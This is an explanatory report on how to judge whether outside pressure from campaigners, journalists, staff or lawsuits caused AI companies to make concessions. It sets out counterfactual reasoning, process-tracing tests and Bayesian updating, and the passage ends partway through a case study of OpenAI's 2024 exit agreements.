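# Measuring and attributing concessions won from AI companies by outside pressure

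## What counts as a concession, and what does it mean to say that pressure won it?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), build the most capable AI systems. They decide for themselves which dangers to test for, how much to publish about the results, which military contracts to sign and who ultimately controls the business. The United States Congress has so far not regulated the technology, so people who want a company to behave differently often pressure it directly. Since 2024 several companies have changed course after such pressure, and campaigners tend to call each change a win. Some of these claims are correct. In other cases the company had already planned the change, state officials forced it, or it would have come a few weeks later without any campaign.

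In this report, a concession is a change in a company's policy, disclosure, structure or product that moves towards what critics had asked for, whatever caused it. Anyone can usually compare documents and dates to establish whether a company made one. To say that pressure won the concession is to make a further claim about why the company acted, which is much harder to establish.

### Who presses AI companies

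Outside pressure means efforts to change a company's conduct by people with no authority inside it, such as campaign groups, journalists, former staff and users. This is a little wider than the usual academic definition. The sociologists King and Soule (2007) wrote of "outsider" movements, meaning collective attempts to change a corporation by its secondary stakeholders, roughly the people it affects who have no formal part in running it. An account of AI companies should also include people acting alone, such as a reporter with a leaked contract or a former employee who speaks up. Current employees are a borderline case, because an engineer who signs an open letter works for the company but may have no say in the decision the letter is about.

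Campaign groups are the most visible of these people. About 400 marched past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 11 July 2026, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). The organisers, a group called Stop the AI Race, demanded only that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing work on new frontier models (the most advanced ones) if all the others credibly do the same. According to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026), marchers at a smaller protest on 17 September made several demands, including a pause until stronger safeguards exist, a global treaty and a local state of emergency, and also urged employees to quit. The wording of a demand affects whether a company is later judged to have moved towards it. A chief executive who promised to pause if rivals did would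 have fully met the July demand but only partly met the September ones.

Campaigners target companies rather than legislators because, according to one explanation quoted in Baron (2003), going through government "takes forever" and corporations can easily lobby against it. They start with customers, use them to put pressure on the company, and then use the company to put pressure on government. This can work even if customers keep buying. Brayden King, a management professor at the Kellogg School of Management, found that consumers rarely change their habits even when they support a boycott. He told Kellogg Insight that activists' influence comes mainly from the threat they pose to a target's reputation, and that companies whose reputation is already weak are the most susceptible.

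Regulators and courts can apply more pressure than campaigners because they can compel companies to act. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over ChatGPT's safety, and in September the state asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October. In November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's law on unfair business practices, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. They want a court order to stop the companies from developing more advanced models, and Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* adds that they cite the companies' own warnings about the technology. Official action makes credit harder to assign. If a company gives in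 to an attorney general whom campaigners had petitioned, the campaigners may have mattered a great deal, or the attorney general might have acted anyway.

### Four kinds of concession

A company can withdraw a practice, as OpenAI did in 2024 when it released former staff from exit agreements that barred them from criticising it. It can publish a document, as Google did in 2025 with the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro (a model card describes a model's abilities, safety tests and limits). It can keep a structure it had planned to change, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it said its nonprofit would stay in control of the business. It can also change a product.

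The four kinds of concession leave different evidence. A published document is dated and public, so its timing is easy to establish, though it may contain little of substance. When a company withdraws a practice, the people affected can often confirm that it has stopped. When a company abandons a plan to change its structure, the only visible event is an announcement, and the size of the concession depends entirely on how serious the plan was. Users notice a product change at once, but the company can usually undo it just as quickly.

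OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, is a clear example of a product change. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, with no transition period, and users protested. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and promised to bring the model back for paying subscribers and watch usage before deciding how long to keep it (Willison, 2025). The protest very likely caused the change, since OpenAI had just carried out the opposite plan and undid it within days. OpenAI did not guarantee that the model would stay, and by February 2026 users were protesting again, this time against its retirement (Fortune, 2026).

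The word "concession" does not imply that the change was good. Altman said during the February protest that people's relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more", and a critic who shares that worry could reasonably think OpenAI should have held firm in August.

Some responses to criticism are not concessions. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) examined 221 boycotts announced between 1990 and 2005 and found that the targeted companies significantly increased statements about their own good works once a boycott began. The increase was larger when the boycott drew more media attention. If a company responds to a boycott over its labour practices by announcing a charitable donation, the pressure has had an effect, but the company has not moved towards what the boycotters wanted. The same is true of an AI company that answers demands for safety testing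 with a new education grant.

### What would have happened otherwise

The counterfactual is what the company would have done without the pressure. The effect of the pressure is the difference between that and what the company did. The idea is common in charity evaluation. The Center for Global Development (2025) gives the example of Pepsi winning a customer from Coca-Cola, which benefits Pepsi but leaves the number of cola drinkers unchanged. Similarly, a nonprofit adds little by winning a contract that another capable nonprofit would have won.

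Pressure can affect whether a change happens, when it happens, and what it contains. Suppose a company releases a model and plans to publish a safety report 60 days later, but publishes on day 20 after critics complain that the report is missing. The pressure brought the report out 40 days sooner. This is acceleration, an effect on when a change happens rather than whether it happens. Campaigners may be tempted to say they won the report itself, but the company would have published it anyway.

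Small changes to the story change the effect of the pressure. If the company had never intended to publish, the effect is the whole report. If it published on day 60 as planned but added a chapter on the risk the critics had raised, the effect is that chapter. If it dropped two chapters to meet the earlier date, the critics gained 40 days and lost two chapters, which could easily leave them worse off.

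Outsiders seldom know what the company had planned, so an estimate of what a campaign won often combines several possible plans, weighted by their likelihood. Suppose the evidence suggests an 80% chance that the company would have published on day 60 and a 20% chance that it would have quietly shelved the report. The campaign then gets credit for an 80% chance of having won 40 days and a 20% chance of having won the report itself. Most of the campaign's expected value may come from the less likely case, because a report that would never have appeared is worth far more than one that appears a little sooner.

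The value of bringing a change forward depends on how many years earlier it happens and how much good it does in that time. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Should we minimize the suffering felt next year* calls this "counterfactual speed-up" and applies it to farm animal campaigns. In its example, an American campaign against cages for hens starts in 1975 and brings the change about 30 years forward. The campaign's direct effect is 30 years multiplied by the yearly benefit to the hens, provided nobody reverses the change. Counting only this would understate the campaign's effect, because groups that would have campaigned for the same change decades later can now work on something else, so every later campaign may move forward too. The calculation requires an estimate of how long the change would have taken without the campaign, which is usually a guess.

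Pressure that changes content is easiest to see when the company goes ahead with the thing critics object to. In March 2026, after a widespread backlash over the risk of mass surveillance inside the United States, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to keep a contract they had recently struck but change its wording. Nobody had formally signed the new language when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) appeared. Altman called the original deal "opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, 2026). The backlash probably shaped the new terms, since they address what people complained about. This is not certain, because OpenAI also described the agreement as rushed, and a company that has rushed a contract may revise it unprompted.

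Counterfactuals also affect how to read success rates. King's research, as CorpComms Magazine (2021) summarised it, found that activists get some form of concession in one in four boycotts that reach the national media. That figure is useful, but it includes some concessions that companies would have made without a boycott, and it leaves out boycotts the national press ignored, which probably succeed less often.

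Luck can also make a good campaign fail or a mediocre one succeed. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt compared the American campaigns for health care reform and for a cap on carbon emissions. Both spent years building broad coalitions and winning over parts of business. Health reform became law in 2010, but the carbon bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might have been "mainly a function of dumb luck". If so, the outcome is weak evidence of which campaign was better run.

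### Measured against what?

A baseline is what a concession is measured against, such as the old arrangement or the company's first proposal. Suppose another invented company spends 100 on safety research, proposes to cut this to 20, and settles at 50 after critics object. The result is a gain of 30 measured against the proposal, but a loss of 50 measured against the old arrangement. Campaigners who say they saved part of the budget and critics who say the company halved it would both be right.

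The effect of the pressure is the difference between where the company ended up, at 50, and where it would have ended up without the pressure. That counterfactual may be neither 100 nor 20. Companies that expect a fight sometimes open with a proposal harsher than the one they want. If this company had always expected to end up at 40, the critics moved it by 10. If it would have gone down to 20, they moved it by 30. A company's first offer is therefore a risky baseline for measuring a campaign's influence.

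*Quality in policy impact evaluation*, a UK government guidance document, warns that comparing outcomes before and after a policy gives only a weak estimate of what would have happened without it, because other things could have changed the outcome in the meantime. It makes an exception for the rare case in which the policy is the only plausible explanation. The same weakness applies when a campaign compares a company's conduct before and after a protest.

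### Promise and practice

Many concessions begin as promises, and their value depends on what the company does next. Scholars of corporate protest have terms for whether companies follow through. In *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?*, Soule (2021) argued that movements do, and sorted the results into concrete concessions, symbolic concessions and symbolic gestures. King (2021), taking the other side of the debate, replied that pressure too often ends in symbolic gestures. King contrasted "coupled" adoption, where a company puts its policy into practice, with "decoupled" adoption, where it announces a policy without changing its practice.

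The best measurement of this gap among AI companies covers the voluntary commitments that sixteen of them made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it had met them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed last, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

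A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its word. The company may still have kept it, since companies have sensible reasons not to describe their defences against theft. The scores also cannot show whether signing changed what a company did, because a company may score well for doing what it was already doing. Wang and colleagues recognise this and recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, partly to reveal whether the commitment made a difference.

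Nobody outside the companies checks such promises systematically. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, found that self-reporting was the only accountability mechanism behind leading AI companies' voluntary commitments. It also argued that competition weakens these commitments, since a company that relaxes its standards gives its rivals a reason to follow. Anyone who claims a victory ought therefore to say whether the campaign won an announcement or the promised behaviour. An announcement is a smaller win, though it may still be valuable because it gives critics something to hold the company to.

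### Who needs to know, and why each may get it wrong

Funders need to know what their money achieved. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2013) looked at a programme whose claimed results worked out at about $70 for each person it stopped from smoking. GiveWell had not vetted the figures, but on their face they compared well with its top charity, which it estimated gained a year of life for about $80. The $70 figure assumes that everyone counted quit because of the programme. If half of them would have quit anyway, the cost for each person it stopped from smoking doubles to $140. Funders also have reasons to overstate a grant's results, because the person who recommended it looks better if the grantee won something. They can also undervalue slow work whose results nobody can trace, favouring work with clear milestones. Teles and Schmitt advise funders to judge a whole portfolio of grants over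 a long period, because credit for any single success is hard to assign.

Campaigners need to know which tactics to repeat, but they also need donations and morale, and a victory helps with both. Teles and Schmitt observe that many groups claim to be the decisive force behind any new law, when no successful effort is the work of one organisation. Someone who persuaded an executive in private may keep quiet, because boasting could end that access. Public claims therefore probably overstate how much loud campaigns contribute.

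A company knows its own plans better than anyone, so its account of why it made a change is valuable, but it has a stake in whether outside pressure gets the credit. McDonnell and King point out that conceding to activists lends credence to their complaint, so a company may prefer to say it had intended the change all along. It may also be tempted to do the opposite and thank the public for its feedback when it was already going to make a popular change.

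Everyone else needs to know whether criticism can achieve what law would. People who dislike regulation have a reason to believe that companies already respond to criticism, and people who have given up on the companies have a reason to dismiss a real change as publicity. The nonprofits that sued in November 2026 argued that no industry has the right to regulate itself when its products are this dangerous. Campaigners who want legislation or a court order give the companies a small piece of evidence against that argument each time they claim to have won a concession by criticism alone.

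## How can one tell whether pressure caused a particular change?

Researchers cannot run a controlled experiment on a single company's decision, because the company either faced the pressure or it did not. There is no second group to compare it with, as there is when half of the patients in a trial receive a drug. Political scientists have the same difficulty explaining why a particular war began, and many use process tracing. Andrew Bennett (2014), who helped develop the method, describes it as the systematic study of evidence within a single case to judge between competing explanations.

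Beach and Pedersen, in *Process Tracing Methods*, compare finding the cause of a particular event to a court trial. One good fingerprint can outweigh a dozen vague witnesses, so a prosecutor does not need a large sample of similar clues. Beach and Pedersen also advise breaking a causal claim into links and looking for the traces each link should have left. When pressure works, critics make a demand, the people who can grant it hear about it and come to think that refusing will hurt them, and they change the company's conduct for that reason. Outsiders usually see only the demand and the change. Beach and Pedersen had the same problem when designing tests of how government ministries bargain over foreign policy. They could test the beginning and end of the process well, but the middle happens in private. They conclude that an inference is only as strong as the weakest test of any link. For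 an AI company, that will nearly always be the test of what its executives were thinking.

### The four tests

The names researchers use for different strengths of evidence come from Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), which grades predictions by how certain and how unique they are. A prediction is certain if it must come true whenever the explanation is right, and unique if no other explanation makes it. Combining the two scales gives four tests.

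A hoop test checks for something that must be true if a claim is true, but could also be true if the claim is false. Van Evera's example is whether a murder suspect was in the state on the day of the killing. If he wasn't, he is innocent, but plenty of innocent people were in the state too. For a claim that protests made a company drop a contract, one hoop is whether the executives knew about the protests, or expected them, before they decided. If they cancelled the contract in February and first heard of any opposition in March, the claim is false. If they knew beforehand, the claim is still possible but gains only a little support.

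A smoking-gun test is the reverse, because its prediction is unique but not certain. Finding the predicted evidence strongly supports the claim, but failing to find it barely weakens the claim. For example, an email in which the chief executive tells colleagues to cancel a contract so that the protests will stop would be almost conclusive evidence that pressure caused the cancellation. The absence of such an email would mean little, because the chief executive could have said the same thing in person.

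Some evidence can both confirm one explanation and rule out the others. Van Evera calls this a doubly decisive test and gives the example of a bank camera that records the robbers' faces, which is enough to convict them and clear everyone else. The closest equivalent inside a company would be a complete and candid recording of the meeting where executives made the decision, which outsiders almost never get.

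Most of the evidence in a news story is a straw in the wind, which means that pressure would not necessarily produce it and other causes could. For example, a story may report that the company's head of policy met the campaigners a week before the announcement. She might have done so even if they had no influence, so the meeting only slightly raises the probability that pressure caused the change. The lack of a meeting would slightly lower it.

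Bennett (2010), in *Process Tracing and Causal Inference*, developed Van Evera's categories, and Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, adapted them into a table that also shows how each result affects rival explanations. Passing a straw-in-the-wind test weakens a hypothesis's rivals slightly, passing a hoop test weakens them somewhat, and passing a smoking-gun test weakens them substantially. Only passing a doubly decisive test eliminates them, and Collier adds that social scientists rarely achieve this. Bennett suggests combining several tests that together support one explanation and rule out the others, and Collier repeats this advice.

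Collier's running example is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse vanishes and its trainer dies from a savage blow to the head. The stable boy was drugged with opium hidden in a curry, and only a member of the trainer's household could have put it there, which clears the stranger who had been lurking near the stables. The trainer could not have struck such a blow himself, which leaves the horse. Much of the case against the horse consists of straws in the wind, so the conclusion depends heavily on having eliminated the other suspects, and it would fail if Holmes had overlooked one. Someone who credits a campaign after ruling out two other causes could likewise be wrong if they never considered a third.

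Experts sometimes disagree about how strong a clue is. In the same story, several sheep in a nearby paddock have recently gone lame, and Holmes infers that the trainer had been practising on them the cut he meant to make on the horse. Collier counts the sheep as a straw in the wind. Beach and Pedersen treat them as strong evidence because so many sheep in a small flock were unlikely to go lame by chance, though they add that the clue would be weak if lameness were common. For an AI company, the equivalent of the lameness rate is how often it makes similar changes anyway. A revision to its usage policy after a protest means little if the company revises the policy every month, but a good deal if it had left the policy alone for three years. James Mahoney, another writer on the method, notes more generally that hoop tests and smoking guns become straws in the wind when there is real doubt about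 the assumptions.

### Putting numbers on it

Researchers now usually treat the four tests as regions on a continuous scale, and the likelihood ratio measures position on that scale. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if pressure caused the change than if it did not. (Beach and Pedersen write the ratio the other way up, so in their book a small number favours the hypothesis.) The rule for combining evidence is a form of Bayes's theorem:

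posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% is odds of 3. The prior is the probability before looking at the evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. If the evidence is not found, the calculation uses the probability of not finding it under each explanation. The table applies the rule to the four tests, using invented figures and a prior of 30%.

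| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if pressure was the cause | Chance if it was not | 30% becomes, if found | 30% becomes, if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 39% | 22% |
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 95% | 2% |

Passing this hoop test provides only weak evidence, about as much as passing a straw-in-the-wind test. When campaigners list facts consistent with their having won, they are often listing hoop tests that their claim has passed.

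Here is a full example, also invented. An AI company has kept its safety test results private. A coalition campaigns for two months to make it publish them, and it does. An analyst starts with a 30% probability (odds of 0.43) that the company would not have published that year without the campaign. She then finds three things.

1. The company published nine days after the campaign's largest burst of press coverage. She thinks this timing is three times as likely if the campaign was the cause, a ratio of 3.
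2. The report follows the headings that the coalition had asked for, a ratio of 2.
3. Before the campaign began, the company had advertised for someone to write public safety reports. She thinks this is half as likely if the campaign was the cause, a ratio of 0.5.

The ratios multiply to 3, which raises the odds from 0.43 to 1.29, a probability of 56%. The campaign is only slightly more likely than not to have made the difference, and an honest headline would reflect that. To reach 90% from the same starting odds, the analyst would need ratios that multiply to 21.

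The result depends heavily on the prior. The same evidence raises a prior of 10% to 25%, one of 50% to 75%, and one of 70% to 88%. Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the campaign won, but writing down their priors lets them see why. When experts disagree about the prior, Beach and Pedersen recommend choosing one that leans against the favoured hypothesis.

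Past campaigns can help to set the prior. King found that one in four boycotts with national coverage gets some concession, but the prior depends on what share of those concessions the boycotts caused. Suppose 100 companies face such boycotts and 25 make concessions. If 10 of the 100 would have made the change over the same period anyway, the boycotts caused 15 of the 25 concessions, which gives a prior of 60%. If 20 would have, the prior is only 20%. (The 10 and 20 are invented, and the calculation assumes that no boycott deterred a company from making a change it had planned.) The prior should be low when campaigners press for something the industry is already moving towards.

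The ratios can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation, meaning that someone who already knew whether the campaign was the cause would learn nothing about one piece from seeing another. Suppose that three newspapers report that insiders credit the campaign, and the analyst gives each report a ratio of 3. Her estimate rises from 56% to 97%. But if all three reporters spoke to the same insider, she has only one piece of evidence, and the estimate should be 79%. She would make the same mistake if she counted the fact that the change came after the protest as one piece of evidence and the fact that it came soon after as another. When pieces of evidence overlap, the ratio for each new piece should reflect only what it adds to the earlier ones.

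Nobody knows these ratios precisely, so an answer of 56% is no more scientific than "slightly more likely than not". The arithmetic is useful mainly because it makes the analyst consider how likely each piece of evidence would be if the campaign had made no difference, a step people tend to skip.

### How far to trust each kind of evidence

Beach and Pedersen distinguish four types of evidence: patterns, sequences of events, traces (such as minutes, whose existence proves that a meeting took place) and accounts of what happened. Claims about AI companies draw on all four.

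The order of events is the easiest evidence to check and makes a good hoop test. But the date that matters is when the company made the decision, and the public sees only the announcement. A company that hears a newspaper is preparing a story may also act before the story appears. And critics who learn that a change is coming can demand it first and then claim credit for it.

The time lag between pressure and a change is ambiguous evidence. A short lag rules out many other causes, because fewer things happen in three days than in three months. But if a change that takes months of work arrives in three days, it must have been under way already, which suggests that the campaign sped it up but did not create it. A long lag is equally consistent with a slow internal process and with coincidence.

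A close match between the demand and the change is useful evidence of pressure if the demand was specific and unusual. Almost anything a company publishes will satisfy a demand to "be more transparent". But if critics ask for the results of a named test in a format that no company has used before, and the company publishes exactly that, there are few explanations other than pressure. If the company meets only the easy demands on a list and ignores the rest, it may have wanted to make those changes anyway.

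Internal documents are often the best evidence, because people who keep records for their own use have a reason to make them accurate. But Beach and Pedersen describe how junior CIA officers in Vietnam wrote pessimistic reports, and their superiors pressed them to make the reports more optimistic before Washington saw them. An AI company's board may likewise receive a softened account of a protest or a safety problem. Someone also chose which documents to leak or produce in court, and the ones left out might support the opposite conclusion.

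Failing to find a document is evidence against a claim only when a true claim would probably have left a document that could be found. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, from a British organisation that evaluates higher-education programmes, borrows the example of feeling for change in a pocket. Finding no coins is strong evidence that there are none, because fingers would have found them. Van Evera's contrasting example is the theory that American leaders plotted the war of 1898 to seize the Philippines from Spain. Their diaries don't mention a plot, which persuades some historians that there was none, while others reply that good plotters leave no records. If investigators obtained every message that a company's executives sent in the relevant month and none mentioned the campaign, that would be strong evidence that the campaign didn't cause the change. The same absence would be very weak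 evidence if a reporter had obtained only six emails, since executives could have discussed the campaign in the others.

Sworn testimony is more reliable than an interview in one respect, because witnesses who lie risk prosecution and the other side can question them. But witnesses still have something at stake, often testify years later, and are prepared by lawyers to answer only what is asked. Beach and Pedersen warn that participants who read other accounts and talk to one another gradually bring their recollections into line, so their accounts are no longer independent. Some also exaggerate how close they were to events. Historians used the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin as an inside source on the Cuban missile crisis, although he did not know about the missiles until after the Americans had found them. A former employee who explains why the board did something may also lack direct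 knowledge of the decision.

Even a small chance that a source is biased makes their report much weaker evidence. Suppose an insider reports that executives gave in to the campaign. If she is reliable, she might say this 80% of the time when it was true and 4% of the time when it was false, a likelihood ratio of 20. If she supports the campaign and would say it regardless, the ratio is 1. A 10% chance that she is biased in this way lowers the overall ratio from 20 to about 6, and a 50% chance lowers it to below 2.

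Earlier refusals are underrated as evidence that pressure caused a change. If a company refused academics' polite requests for test results for a year, then agreed a week into a public campaign, it is much harder to argue that it had always meant to publish them. The refusals need to concern the same request and be recent, because a company that refused in 2024 may have changed its mind by 2026 for its own reasons. If the company also grants similar requests from people who apply no pressure, it probably did not need pressure this time. Comparing many companies at once extends this approach but has its own statistical problems.

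### When the company gives its own reason

Companies usually explain why they changed something, but news reports give these explanations more weight than they deserve. Beach and Pedersen advise caution when an account suits the person giving it and more trust when it does not. An executive who says publicly that protesters forced the change is admitting something awkward, and would rarely do so if it were false.

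A denial is much weaker evidence than an admission, because a company has reasons to deny yielding to pressure whether or not it did, such as fear of inviting more demands. Suppose that companies that gave in admit it 10% of the time, and companies that did not give in credit their critics 1% of the time. If the prior probability that a company gave in is 30%, an admission raises it to 81% and a denial lowers it only to 28%.

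Companies can also choose whom to credit. Thanking state officials, academics or civic leaders makes a company look responsible, while thanking the protesters outside its offices makes it look weak. The credit may be accurate, since a company under attack often does consult respectable people and act on their advice. But without the protests, those people might not have raised the issue, or the company might not have listened to them. Dates help show whether the protests mattered. If the officials first wrote to the company after campaigners had petitioned them, the campaign may have worked through the officials. If they wrote six months before the petition, they may already have been persuading the company when the protesters joined in.

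Companies have less reason to avoid thanking their users, since doing so is good publicity whether or not the users caused the change. Altman's "we hear you all" about GPT-4o was therefore much weaker evidence that pressure worked than the speed with which OpenAI reversed its decision.

One can check whether the company gives the same reason for the change in private as in public. Beach and Pedersen think a justification given both in speeches and in confidential discussions is more likely to be the real one. An all-staff memo hardly counts as private, though, because any executive at a large AI company must expect it to leak.

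### Rival explanations

Seven rival explanations come up often enough that it is worth checking all of them every time.

| Rival explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Prior plans | Budgets, job adverts, drafts or public promises that date from before the campaign |
| Staff pressure | Resignations or an internal petition, and a change that fits the staff's demands better than the campaign's |
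| Competitors | Other companies made the same change first, or companies that nobody criticised made it too |
| Law or litigation | A lawsuit, a regulator's letter, or a new legal duty about to take effect |
| An accident | A safety failure or security breach that would have forced a response with no critics present |
| Cost | The old practice had become expensive, or the change saves money |
| Commercial interest | Large customers or investors wanted the change, or it makes the product easier to sell |

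Evidence can be consistent with a campaign having caused a change and still count against that explanation. For example, a company might publish a safety framework a week after a protest and a day before a law would have required it. If a company responding to protesters would publish that week 20% of the time, and a company responding to the law would do so 60% of the time, the date favours the law over the protest by three to one.

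The rival explanations in the table often work together. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier accepted that competing explanations need not exclude one another, and endorsed later work on other ways they can be related. A lawsuit is a rival explanation to a campaign if the plaintiffs would have sued anyway, but it is one of the campaign's methods if campaigners found the plaintiffs and paid their lawyers. Similarly, if users protest and a company gives in because it fears losing subscribers, its motive is commercial, but the protest created that motive.

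The updating rule requires explanations that exclude one another and cover every possibility, so an analyst with two suspected causes should compare four explanations: the campaign alone, the lawsuit alone, both, or neither. The analyst should then split "both" into two cases. Each cause may have been enough on its own, which is overdetermination, or the company may have given in only because it faced both. The observable facts may be nearly identical in the two cases, and sometimes nobody can tell which it was.

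### Contribution analysis

Some evaluators think it is better to ask whether a campaign contributed to a change than whether it was *the* cause. They prefer contribution analysis, a method that John Mayne devised. Mayne's *Making causal claims* (2012), a brief from the agricultural research learning initiative ILAC, starts from the fact that an intervention is often one of several factors and could not have produced the result alone. It can still have made a difference if it was a necessary part of a package of causes that together were enough to produce the result. Mayne called this a contributory cause.

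J. L. Mackie's theory of causation contains a similar idea. As Strevens (2007) summarises it, a cause is not enough to produce the effect alone, but it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that is enough, though other sets could produce the effect too. For example, a company might abandon a plan after a leaked memo, a public campaign and threats of resignation from its engineers. If none of these would have worked alone, and the company would have kept the plan had any one been missing, all three are causes in Mackie's sense, even though something else, such as a court order, could have had the same result.

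The evaluator writes down a theory of change, which Nielsen describes as an account of how and why the intervention should work and which surrounding factors work with it. The evaluator then looks for evidence that each step happened and that its assumptions held, considers other explanations for the result, and revises the theory where it is weak. TASO's *Contribution analysis briefing* quotes Befani and Mayne's 2014 standard that it is reasonable to conclude the intervention was a contributory cause if the evidence confirms the theory of change and the evaluator has accounted for the other major influences.

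This approach suits campaigns that work alongside many allies, and it lets them claim part of the credit for a change rather than all or none. It can be too generous, though. Most campaigns can produce a plausible account in which they were one factor among several, and an evaluator who checks only the steps in that account may never test whether the company would have done the same without them. *Models of Causality and Causal Inference (2022)* separates approaches that look for the right combination of causes from those that also require a detailed chain from cause to effect. Process tracing supplies that chain, and an evaluator can use it to test each step of a theory of change.

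The two approaches can give different answers when a change is overdetermined. If a campaign and its press coverage were enough to make a company change, but a pending court order would have forced the same change that week anyway, the campaign was still a cause on Mackie's definition. However, it made no counterfactual difference, which should matter to a funder deciding whether to pay for a similar campaign. Even when every factor in a package was necessary, contribution analysis does not settle how to divide the credit among them, which requires a separate method.

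### A checklist for news stories

1. What did the company change, and compared with what: its old practice, or a proposal it had only just made?
2. Is the claim that pressure caused the change, brought it forward, or altered its content?
3. Did the people who decided know about the demand, or expect it, before they decided? If not, the claim fails.
4. What had the company said or done about the issue before anyone campaigned? Look for published plans, and for earlier refusals of the same request.
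5. Does the change match the demand in some specific detail that the company would have been unlikely to choose for itself?
6. What else happened in the preceding weeks? Go through all seven rivals, including the dull ones such as cost.
7. Who is giving the reason, and does it suit them? Do several reports trace back to one person?
8. How likely would each piece of evidence be if the campaign had made no difference? Pick a prior, multiply the ratios, then repeat with a prior that a sceptic would accept. If the answer crosses 50% between the two, the story has not established that the campaign won.

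## Why did OpenAI withdraw its exit agreements in 2024?

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it would no longer hold them to promises never to criticise the company. A journalist had revealed the promises six days earlier. The timing strongly suggests the two events were connected, but OpenAI's executives said they had begun fixing part of the problem a month before the story appeared. Pressure may also have mattered much more to some parts of the concession than to others.

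### What departing staff had to sign

Equity, or part ownership of the company, often makes up most of what an OpenAI employee expects to earn. It vests, or becomes the employee's own, on a schedule set in the contract. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock market, so to turn them into cash, staff had to wait for a tender offer, a sale the company organises occasionally.

The Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) described OpenAI's exit agreement. People who signed it could not criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed broke its terms. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Secrecy agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but threatening to take back pay that people have already earned is unusual.

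OpenAI also gave people little time to decide. In two cases that Vox examined in a second report, the exit papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for two more weeks, a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Another former employee refused to sign the first version and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his shares but told him that he would be shut out of future tender offers unless he signed, which meant he could keep the shares but might never be able to sell them.

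The terms dated from at least 2019, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI backpedals on scandalous tactic to silence former employees* (2024). They lasted partly because they were secret. The online post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reported that many current employees had not known about them, so few people could object.

### From the first report to the memo

Piper's first report appeared on Friday 17 May, days after the resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on the long-term dangers of AI. After publication, a spokesperson said that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

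On Saturday Sam Altman apologised and admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said he had not known about it and that the company was already changing the wording. He repeated that nobody would lose vested equity for refusing to sign, but he did not announce that everyone who had already signed would be released from their agreements.

On 22 May, Vox published its second report, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. The same day, OpenAI told staff that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from the ones they had signed. It said the same in a statement to Vox.

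In the memo, sent to former employees on Thursday, OpenAI promised not to cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, according to CNBC's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*. It also said it would not enforce non-disparagement terms or non-solicitation terms, which typically stop departing employees from recruiting former colleagues.

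OpenAI's public statement did not release former employees whose non-disparagement agreements were mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. That is probably why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported the release of "a majority" of past employees rather than all. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* noted soon afterwards that few people had publicly confirmed receiving a release, though some may have had other reasons for staying silent.

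Daniel Kokotajlo, who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, had said publicly that he gave up a huge sum to avoid signing an exit agreement. Read literally, the memo meant that he still owned his equity, but Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* reported that it was unclear whether former employees who had refused to sign would get theirs back.

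Ordinary duties of confidentiality remained after OpenAI withdrew the exit agreements. In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns about AI's risks, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported.

### Had OpenAI already planned the change?

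OpenAI had kept the terms for about five years and withdrew them within a week of their exposure. The changes also matched what Piper had exposed, since OpenAI dropped both the lifelong ban on criticism and the threat to equity. Lawyers can delete a clause and send a memo within days once executives tell them to, so the speed does not suggest that work on the changes had begun earlier.

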